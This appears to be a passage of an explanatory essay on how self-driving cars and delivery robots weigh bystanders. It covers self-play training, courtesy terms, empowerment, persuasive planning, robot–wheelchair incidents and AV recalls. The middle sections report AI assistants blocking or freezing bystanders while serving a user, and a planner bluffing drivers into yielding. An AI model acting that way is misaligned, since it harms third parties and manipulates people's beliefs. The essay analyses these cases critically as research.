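In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy through self-play on a far larger scale than before, with no human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

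One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. To stop them all behaving alike, the researchers gave each one a different reward. For example, the penalty for a collision at speed v was

α + 0.1·|v|

with α drawn at random between 0 and 3 for each road user. At 10 metres per second, a collision cost the most reckless road users 1 point and the most careful ones 4, while reaching a goal earned 1. The penalties for running red lights, uncomfortable driving and drifting out of the lane varied as well. Some road users drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

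Each simulated road user had access only to its own settings. Up to 5% of them occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The researchers excluded these faulty drivers' experience from training, so the policy learned to cope with them without learning to drive like them. This setup directly addresses the problem of the overly submissive crowd, because the policy can't count on anyone making room.

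The simulated cars learned to merge without anyone programming them to. In a test where an obstruction forced several lanes into one, cars crashed early in training. Later, only those in the rightmost lane got through. After about 100 billion simulated steps, all the cars merged reliably.

However, the policy responds only to the current positions and speeds of those around it, so it can't take into account that a particular driver refused to give way ten seconds earlier. The reward also has no term for the delay that one road user causes another.

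The researchers then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without any further training. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | What controlled the other vehicles | Best earlier result | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Rules, along the middle of the lane | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Rules, along recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Rules, with lane changes | 83 | 92 |

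These are excellent results for a policy that had never seen the benchmarks' recorded traffic. The researchers devised the combined Waymax score because that benchmark doesn't have one. When all the traffic consisted of copies of the policy with safety-first settings, they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare that figure with the average for American drivers, about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison isn't fair, because the human figure comes from real roads with drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while every driver in the simulation was a copy of the same network and drove carefully.

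They also describe the policy as driving "amidst human drivers" in recorded scenarios. This is easy to misread because, in nuPlan and Waymax, the recordings supplied the streets and everyone's starting positions, but a formula then controlled the speed of the other vehicles. The benchmarks show that the policy can handle real street layouts and imperfect sensor data, but provide no direct evidence of whether a human driver would yield to it.

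On a separate test of realism, the self-play policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recorded drivers and 0.50 for a policy that never moved. Its score was therefore only about halfway between the other two.

Other researchers have found the approach hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt using open software, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the gap between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

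### Log replay and reactive traffic

Benchmarks that start from recorded traffic can move the other road users in two ways. In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In reactive simulation, a model controls them and they respond to the car.

Log replay uses real human movement, but it replays only how people responded to the original car. Suppose the original car waited and the driver behind held speed. A planner that merges in the replay will crash, even if 95% of real drivers would have braked for it. If the original car instead merged and the driver braked, the replayed driver brakes even when the tested car hangs back, so a hesitant planner gets a gap it did nothing to open. Conditional prediction has the same limit.

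Reactive simulation has different biases. Many benchmarks use the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)² ]

where a is its normal acceleration limit, v its speed, v₀ the speed it would like to drive, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. Suppose a driver is travelling at exactly the desired speed when another car cuts in and leaves half the desired gap. The formula gives 1 − 1 − 4, so the driver brakes at four times a. This happens at once and every time. A driver who follows this formula is never on the phone and never speeds up to keep someone out, so the test flatters planners that cut in.

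Such drivers can also make a planner look worse. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions the self-play policy had in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the rule-driven cars, such as swerving into the tested car. Another 41.7% began with two road users already overlapping. They judged only five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, the cars react but pedestrians replay their recorded paths. Four of the policy's 15 collisions there involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them.

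The researchers assessed their own policy, so an outside review would be more convincing. Even so, when a planner is this good, its remaining collisions may be due more to how the simulated people behave than to the planner.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether a little human data could make self-play fit in better with people. They first trained an imitation model τ on a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained a self-play policy π to minimise

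L_PPO + λ · E[ D_KL(τ ‖ π) ]

L_PPO is the ordinary reinforcement-learning term, which falls as the policy gets better at earning reward. D_KL measures how far the policy's choices differ from those of the imitation model in the same situation, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

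They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenarios, first among copies of themselves and then in log replay. A collision counted as "at fault" only if the tested car caused it.

| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | All collisions in log replay | At-fault collisions in log replay | Left the road in log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
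| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. An imitation-based model trained on 52 days of driving did worse, with an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. This is the best evidence so far that self-play needs only a small amount of human data to learn human conventions.

The improvement is narrow because the policy also left the road more than twice as often. It completed 96.8% of scenarios without a collision or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% for pure self-play.

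Log replay also makes the drop in at-fault collisions hard to interpret. The researchers describe the pure self-play policy as driving through narrow gaps, while the policy with human data waits for others to pass. Waiting is safer when nobody else can react, so extra caution would reduce at-fault collisions in this test even if it had nothing to do with human conventions. Collisions that were *not* the tested car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. That could be chance, or the car could have waited where the recorded driver had kept going, and the replayed traffic hit it from behind.

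## Whether the objective counts bystanders' goals

So far, the driver in the merging example has lost 2 by yielding. Suppose the driver loses 12 instead, because the driver is in a loaded lorry and will struggle to get back up to speed. The driver would still lose 100 by holding speed if the car merges, so the driver still yields. A car whose objective counts only its own progress still gains 10 by merging, so it merges.

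A car that gave the driver's payoff the same weight as its own would wait, because merging would be worth 10 − 12 = −2 and waiting would be worth 0. With a weight of w on the driver's payoff, merging is worth 10 − 12w, so the car waits if w is above 0.83. When yielding lowered the driver's payoff by only 2, the car would wait only if w was above 5.

Better prediction makes things worse for the lorry driver. A planner that estimates an 80% chance that the driver will yield waits, because merging has an expected value of −12. A planner with a perfect model of the driver predicts with certainty that the driver will brake, so it merges.

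### Ruling out collisions

The simplest protection for bystanders is a collision constraint. It doesn't help the lorry driver, because a planner that predicts the driver will brake also predicts no collision.

Requiring a gap large enough that the driver behind never has to brake hard would help somewhat. But this stricter constraint gives the planner no reason to pick the least disruptive of the permitted plans. The developer or regulator who sets the distance also decides in advance how much disruption is acceptable, and that distance is the same whether the vehicle behind is a loaded lorry or an empty hatchback.

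### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to the car's objective. They work with costs, which the car tries to keep low:

C_R = C_self + λ_c · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort. C_H is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in some better alternative. The weight λ_c sets how much the difference between C_H and C_alt counts in the car's objective.

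They try three versions of the alternative: the car isn't on the road, it exists only to help the driver, or it carries on as it was. For the lorry, all three mean an undisturbed drive, so the courtesy term is 12 and the car waits if λ_c is above 0.83.

The choice of alternative changes what the courteous car does when it is coming from the left and a human driver wants to turn right into its path. If the comparison is with a car that carries on as it was, the courteous car goes first. With either of the other two alternatives, it slows down and lets the human turn.

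Sun and colleagues say that they subtract C_alt so that the car isn't penalized for costs it didn't cause, since those penalties could make it too cautious. This explanation isn't quite right, because C_alt is the same for every plan the car compares, so subtracting it alone can't change which plan it chooses. The max(0, …) can change the choice because it removes any credit for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. In the right-turn case, slowing down would help the driver, but the car gets no credit for that and keeps going.

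The "carry on as it was" version also has a loophole. The planner recalculates C_alt at every step from what the car was just doing. Once the car has started to cut across, the planner compares its plan with continuing to cut across, so finishing the manoeuvre adds no courtesy cost.

In simulation, as λ_c (the weight on courtesy) rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged and the human braked less. When the human was driving slightly faster, the selfish car still cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across the human's path, while the courteous one waited in the middle until the human had passed.

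In one scenario, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get around a blockage, with a human driver approaching and a third vehicle behind it. With a high λ_c, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the human driver had passed. The objective counted only the human driver's inconvenience, so delaying the third vehicle carried no penalty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this maneuver may be impractical on real roads.

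They also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They used 100 of 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California to learn one cost function with the term and another without it. On the other 53, the version with courtesy produced paths significantly closer to the drivers' actual paths and left more room for the driver behind. This is decent evidence that drivers take some account of the person they pull in front of, although a driver who leaves room only for their own safety would look similar.

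A designer can't copy the courtesy weight λ_c from the human data into a car whose other weights came from somewhere else, because adding courtesy changed the other learned weights too. The weight on keeping to the speed limit fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000. Sun and colleagues also doubt that a car should be exactly as courteous as the average driver, and suggest a higher courtesy weight when the car has no passengers. Their courtesy term covers only one other driver, and in the highway test they treated the remaining vehicles as moving obstacles.

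### Keeping other people's options open

A courtesy term requires an estimate of what the other person wants, which a machine often doesn't have. An alternative is to protect people's ability to do whatever it is they want to do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this ability with a quantity called empowerment:

E(s) = I(A; S_H | s)

Here, s is the current situation, A is the sequence of actions the person takes over the next H steps, and S_H is the situation at the end. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final situation. If every sequence the person could take leads to the same final situation, E is zero.

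Suppose someone at a crossing of two corridors can walk in any of four directions or stand still, and picks each option equally often. The five options lead to five different places, so the person's empowerment one step ahead is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a robot blocks one direction, trying to go that way has the same result as standing still, and empowerment falls to 1.92 bits. If robots block all four directions, it falls to zero. None of these values depends on where the person was going.

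A weakness of empowerment is that it doesn't distinguish good results from bad ones. In the lorry example, yielding and holding lead to two different futures whether the car merges or waits, so the driver has 1 bit of empowerment either way, even though one of those futures is a crash. Calculating further ahead would lower the driver's empowerment after a crash, because a wrecked lorry can't go anywhere, but having to brake would still hardly affect it. Empowerment is much better suited to blocked routes than to near misses or delays.

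Yang and colleagues study an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, in a space shared with a bystander. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant.

Their theorem gives a condition for this. Call an assistant's action a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, with later steps counting slightly less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander loses overall if

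η · δ > ε

If 20 extra trade-offs each lose the bystander 0.1 bits, the total loss is at least 2 bits. If the other gains total no more than 1.5 bits, the bystander is worse off. This argument does little more than compare losses with gains, but it helps identify situations to examine, such as those with doorways that the assistant can close. It can't predict how often a trained assistant will close them, so the experiments matter more.

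### Disempower-Grid

For those experiments, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point, and get a new goal somewhere else. Both follow fixed path-planning programs, while the assistant is trained by reinforcement learning over episodes of 50 steps.

The researchers trained assistants with two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither gave the bystander any weight. They also varied what the assistant could do, and generated 100 random layouts for each level of ability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

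| What the assistant could do | Maximise user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows and a very large one in the last. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Among the assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so obstructed the bystander less often.

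The researchers offer an explanation for the last row. The assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user, and freezing the bystander for three steps removed that noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it already allowed for those movements and had less to gain from freezing the bystander. If this is right, how a planner models a bystander can affect how badly it treats them, even when its objective ignores them. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

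In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistants interfered in different ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another rearranged the boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant never let them out because the user had no reason to go there.

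As with courtesy, the result in the corner case depends heavily on the reference behavior used for comparison. Yang and colleagues compare against an assistant that acts at random, so it sometimes moves the box by accident. If they had compared against an assistant that did nothing, the bystander in the corner would have lost nothing.

The headline range of 27% to 96% also needs some care, because the paper's definition includes any drop in empowerment, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders might therefore score around 50%, and the figures in the first two rows are not far from that. The striking result is the 96%, which depends on giving the assistant a button that freezes people.

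A grid of 25 squares is also crowded, so almost any box is in somebody's way. Real bystanders can complain, walk round or learn to avoid the assistant, but the simulated one kept following the same program. The software's estimates covered only three steps and assumed that the assistant would move at random during them. They therefore measured how much room the assistant had left the bystander, but not how the assistant would respond if the bystander tried to use that room. The experiments are good evidence that an assistant can harm a bystander even when nothing in its objective rewards doing so. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in homes or offices.

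One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before reaching their goal. An assistant that counted only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant weighted both people equally, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

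Software assistants can have this problem too. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants that were built around one user but affected someone else. Some assistants exposed one person's stored data to another, and some mistook a third person's speech for the user's instructions. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how common such problems are.

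### Who sets the weights

The designer chooses both λ_c and the equal weighting in the joint objective, since the mathematics determines neither. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the designer scored the payoffs. If the designer had scored the lorry's delay at 8 instead of 12, an equal-weight car would have merged.

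The developer usually decides how much weight bystanders' goals get, and the developer's customers are the passengers and the people who order deliveries. A passenger who finds the car too timid can switch to a competitor, but a lorry driver held up by the car has no such option. Customers also notice a late arrival more easily than a delay imposed on a stranger. I expect commercial pressure to lower the weight on bystanders' goals unless complaints, courts or regulators raise it again.

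### Planning to change someone's mind

The best-response planners described earlier take a driver's goals as given and predict what the driver will do. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a planner that also chooses movements to change what the driver intends to do.

In their model, each driver is either a leader, who means to go first, or a follower, who means to give way. The human driver watches the car, estimates which role it has, and tends to switch to the opposite one. The car's planner looks five seconds ahead in two stages. It first predicts how each of 11 possible speed profiles would change the driver's estimate, then predicts how the driver would behave after possibly switching roles. It picks the profile with the best expected result, as long as the predicted chance of staying at least 7.5 metres apart is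 at least 98%.

They tested the planner in simulation at a junction without traffic lights. The car and the human-driven vehicle started roughly 20 metres from the point where their paths crossed, at about 4 metres per second, and whoever reached the entry line first had the right of way. The table shows how often the car got there first in 1,000 runs:

| Human driver's starting intention | Car that doesn't persuade | Car that persuades |
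|---|---|---|
| Go first | 0% | 87.8% |
| Give way | 97.9% | 96.4% |

None of the runs ended in a collision. The persuasion also usually worked on more stubborn drivers. The car assumed that drivers were certain to switch when they reconsidered, but when the chance was only 30% each time, the car still got there first in 78.1% of runs.

But a little uncertainty in the car's model was enough to stop it from going first. When it put the chance that the other driver would switch at 95%, it never went first against a driver who had meant to lead, because the remaining 5% exceeded the 2% risk allowed by its 98% safety requirement.

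The "human" in these tests was a program that reasoned as the planner expected, so the 87.8% is not an estimate of how many people would give way. The car's reward included its own progress, its control effort and collisions, but not the human's delay.

### Communication or manipulation

There is a good case that this is ordinary road communication. Someone has to go second, and hesitation is bad for everyone, as videos of self-driving cars stopping and starting at junctions show. Human drivers edge forward to claim a turn or slow down early to offer one. He and colleagues argue that shaping intentions this way encourages cooperation and improves safety and efficiency. At their junction, the driver probably lost a few seconds.

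The planner is arguably manipulating the other driver, because it chooses its movements for their effect on the driver's beliefs and values that effect only for what the car gains. The objective doesn't require those beliefs to be true. A company can also install the same bluff in thousands of cars and refine it with data from every encounter, whereas a human driver bluffs at one junction at a time. Other drivers have no comparable way to study the car.

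A useful way to tell a bluff from an honest signal is to suppose that the driver knows the car's whole policy, including what it will do if they refuse to give way. Only the honest signal would still work. When a car backs up slightly at a four-way stop because it is going to wait, a driver who knows this has even more reason to go.

Disclosure alone doesn't make a movement communication, because disclosure makes threats more effective. Drivers yield to a car that deliberately pushes in 3% of the time because they know it might. So the test also has to include whether a driver who refuses to yield ends up worse off than if the car had never tried. If not, and the movement would still work on a fully informed driver, it seems fair to call it communication.

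The persuasive planner probably fails the first part. Its safety requirement makes the car yield whenever there is a slight chance that the driver won't. A driver who knew this could keep going, and the car would stop. So at least until the car is too close to the junction to stop, the persuasion works mainly on drivers who don't know how readily it would yield.

A manoeuvre can pass the test and still be inconsiderate. A car could signal honestly and leave the lorry driver free to refuse, yet still lower the driver's payoff by 12 when they agree out of politeness. The planner has to account for that loss through the weight it gives the driver's payoff.

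### Delivery robots and wheelchair users

A delivery robot carries no passenger, and its customer is usually indoors, so nearly everyone it meets is a bystander. Most people on foot can step around it, but someone in a wheelchair may need the strip of pavement or the kerb ramp that the robot is occupying.

In 2019, the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship delivery robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a kerb ramp. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, the robots apparently waited in the ramps before crossing the road. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, quotes what seems to be the same woman, who had just crossed a busy junction, as saying "I found myself sitting in the street". The robot hadn't touched her, so its behaviour would have fully satisfied a collision constraint.

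A courtesy term could also miss the problem if it used the average pedestrian's delay. Suppose the robot saves 10 seconds by waiting in the ramp instead of beside it. Each person on foot loses 1 second going round it, and a wheelchair user loses 60. If one passer-by in 100 uses a wheelchair, the average loss is about 1.6 seconds, so a robot that weighs strangers' time equally with its own will still wait in the ramp. It would leave the ramp clear for a wheelchair user only if it recognised that one was coming.

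In September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. It then stopped, and Chaney ran into it while accelerating to get past. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that the scooter had been malfunctioning since the collision. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, as well as death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision.

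Serve said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot had come to a full stop, its fail-safe response to a person close by. The encounter looks like the side-to-side dance that robots and pedestrians get into in corridors, except that a person on a scooter can't sidestep. Stopping is a sensible fail-safe if the danger is a moving robot hitting someone, but a poor one when somebody is already moving towards the spot where the robot stops. Serve expressed regret and said it would make improvements.

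*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reports interviews with 15 people with mobility disabilities, all of whom worried about competing with robots for scarce pavement. Some expected to have to back up or leave the pavement, and one pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Three said that a robot that stops to give way may stop exactly where the wheelchair needs to go. Turning a manual wheelchair takes effort and careful positioning, so getting around a stationary robot can still be hard.

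The same study includes interviews with eight people who research or build robots. One engineer said their company prioritizes tasks with high impact and low effort. When a company measures impact by the number of people affected, accessibility features get lower priority. Ranking tasks this way sets a weight on bystanders, as λ_c does, although nobody writes it into the objective.

### How common the problem is

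Observational studies are small, and their results depend heavily on where the robots operate. A five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021, described in Policy Options, recorded 40 dangerous near misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and 60 encounters of moderate risk. The robots were to blame in most cases. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a paper on robots in crowded streets, summarises earlier field observations that also found distractions, obstructions and accessibility problems.

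Participants in other pilots, run in several cities, described no significant conflicts with pedestrians (Streetsblog SF, 2022). But each city had fewer than 10 robots, and some of the usual routes had very few people on them.

In Chicago, where two companies operate delivery robots, resident Josh Robertson started a petition to pause the robots until the city released its findings on safety and on compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act. By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed it and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The reports show that problems occur but not how often, because people who already object to the robots are the most likely to submit them.

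By March 2026 the petition had more than 3,700 signatures, and one alderman had refused to let the robots expand further in his ward. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) quotes Mayor Brandon Johnson as saying there is clearly a need for such deliveries. The pilot runs until May 2027.

Some incidents involve several robots at once. In late August 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement as they left their station. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco apologised and said a deployment error had made several of them change route at the same time. In the interviews with people with mobility disabilities, 14 of the 15 had reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement.

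### What the operators say

Serve Robotics promises people more than any of the objectives described above would give them. In *Our commitments to accessibility*, the company says that its robots recognise wheelchairs and other mobility aids, and will yield or leave the pavement "rather than requiring anyone to move". This amounts to giving the person fixed priority, without weighing their time against the robot's. Remote operators can step in, and each robot carries a customer service number in braille and raised lettering. The company gives no figures on how often its robots give way as promised.

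Operators also point to benefits for disabled people. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco is sharing data about pavement hazards with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Several of the interviewees with mobility disabilities liked the idea of robots reporting potholes and blocked routes. But these reports don't help someone who needs a ramp that a robot is occupying. Serve Robotics' *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone* correctly mentions that delivery robots benefit from kerb ramps built for wheelchair users, but the conflict arises because both need the same ramps.

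A robot can reliably give way only if it has somewhere to go. In *Behavioral Conflict Avoidance Between Humans and Quadruped Robots in Shared Environments*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present software that makes a four-legged robot retreat when it predicts a conflict with someone approaching, then return to its task once they have passed. They criticise planners that avoid collisions but ignore how the robot changes people's movements. The software chooses where to retreat based on safety, distance and nearby obstacles, so the robot can back out of a narrow corridor instead of forcing its way through. A delivery robot halfway up a kerb ramp may have only the road behind it, so it would have to check that the ramp was free before starting to cross.

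In October 2026, as trials of delivery robots spread in Britain, the walking charity Living Streets called for the robots to be banned from pavements, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

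## What crashes, recalls and police encounters show

When a planner fails in a simulator, researchers can look up exactly what it predicted. After a crash on a public road, that information usually stays with the company, and everyone else has to work backwards from the damage. A car that pulls out in front of someone may have relied on them to brake. It may also have failed to detect them, misjudged their speed, or steered less accurately than it planned. Four questions help to tell these explanations apart:

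- What did the software predict?
- What did the person actually do?
- What cause does the official record name?
- How much of the explanation is still inference?

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independently investigates a small number of serious crashes and names a probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, opens inquiries into suspected defects. It also publishes recall reports, but the companies write these and sometimes leave the cause blank. Cars rarely have to go back to a garage when self-driving software is recalled. In most of the cases below, the company had already updated the software when it filed the report.

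### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't predict that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk.

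The software also kept changing its classification of her. Smart Cities Dive lists the labels as vehicle, pedestrian and "other". But Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the investigators' finding that the software "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian", so "pedestrian" in that list is probably a mistake for "bicycle". A correct label might not have helped much, since the software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

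*Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, says the software also reset its tracking each time it changed Herzberg's label, and so failed to register that she was moving into the car's path. A constant-velocity forecast, p_H + v_H·t, needs at least two past positions to estimate v_H. If the software discards the earlier positions, its estimate of v_H can fall to zero, and the forecast then leaves the person where they are. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about 7 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is roughly two lanes.

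| Time before impact | Distance at 40 mph | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | Detected Herzberg |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | Treated her as a stationary obstacle partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her |
| Milliseconds later | 27 m | Reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and dropped that plan |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
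| 0.2 s | 4 m | Alerted the operator that it was slowing down |

At 40 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop, so with 1.2 seconds left it was already slightly too late to avoid her by braking alone. Uber had also switched off the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually.

The Uber crash is the best-documented case of a planner treating a person as a fixed object, at least for part of the approach. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not the planner's treatment of the pedestrian, and lists Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reports that the unit running the tests had no standalone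 safety division or formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash it had gone from two people per car to one.

The software didn't brake in time because its forecast was wrong, and the operator was too distracted to step in. Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, when the car was over 70 metres away. That is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible. Nothing in the account suggests that the software needed to know what Herzberg wanted or how she would react to the car. An ordinary constant-velocity forecast would probably have been enough if the software had kept track of her.

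### Wrong forecasts in later recalls

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, attributed two of its recalls to wrong predictions. In 2022, an oncoming car hit a Cruise car that was turning left. Cruise's software had predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, but it went straight. In 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco because its software predicted the movement of the bus's rear section from that of the front. Only the 2022 crash involved a mistake about what a driver had decided to do.

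A similar mistake led Waymo to recall 444 vehicles in February 2024. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

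Waymo wrote that its software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". It didn't say what the wrong prediction was, and entered "not reported" as the cause. The software may have predicted that the pickup would follow directly behind the tow truck, or that it would drive in the direction it was facing, but both are guesses. Nobody was steering the pickup, so this is weak evidence about how Waymo models people. It is better evidence of the risk of running one model across a fleet, because two human drivers might have made different mistakes, or only one might have made a mistake.

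Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, had a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 that depended on another driver's decision. A car was slowly approaching from the side. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the empty robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The driver instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles.

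This is the opposite of relying too much on other people to give way. The planner predicted that the driver wouldn't yield, but the driver did. In the merging example, the driver's penalty for braking unnecessarily is only 2. On a real road, the same mismatch can cause a crash because the robotaxi has already acted on its prediction, in this case presumably by aiming for the space behind the moving car.

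Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*. The confidence matters as much as the inaccuracy. Suppose the planner gives braking in its own lane a penalty of 5 whatever the other car does, and steering right a penalty of 1 if the other car keeps going and 100 if it stops. Steering has the lower expected penalty only if the chance that the other car keeps going is above about 96%. If the software puts that chance at 99%, it calculates an expected penalty of about 2 for steering. If the true chance is 80%, the expected penalty is about 21. With a forecast of 80%, the software would still have favoured the wrong outcome in Las Vegas, but the planner would have braked.

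### A considerate rule with a wrong forecast

Waymo's school-bus recall involved both prediction and the planner's objective. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from getting in the way of what the company calls priority vehicles, including buses.

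In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software sometimes determined that a car stopping for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

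This filing explains the cause more fully than the others do. The software already had the features for making way, but they caused this problem only after Waymo changed the prediction method. The bus driver was keeping the bus still and telling everyone else to stay still too. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The planner gave weight to another road user's progress, as critics of selfish planners recommend, and the result was worse than if it had ignored the bus driver's progress. A courtesy term can fail in the same way, because if the planner is wrong about what someone wants, giving that person's goals more weight pushes it further toward the wrong action. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer put making way above staying stopped for a school bus. In the terms used earlier, staying stopped became more like a constraint.

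Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but this may not have solved the wider problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the late-2025 update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The cars may have passed buses for a different reason in these later cases, so the violations don't show that the original explanation was wrong.

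### Was Avride too assertive?

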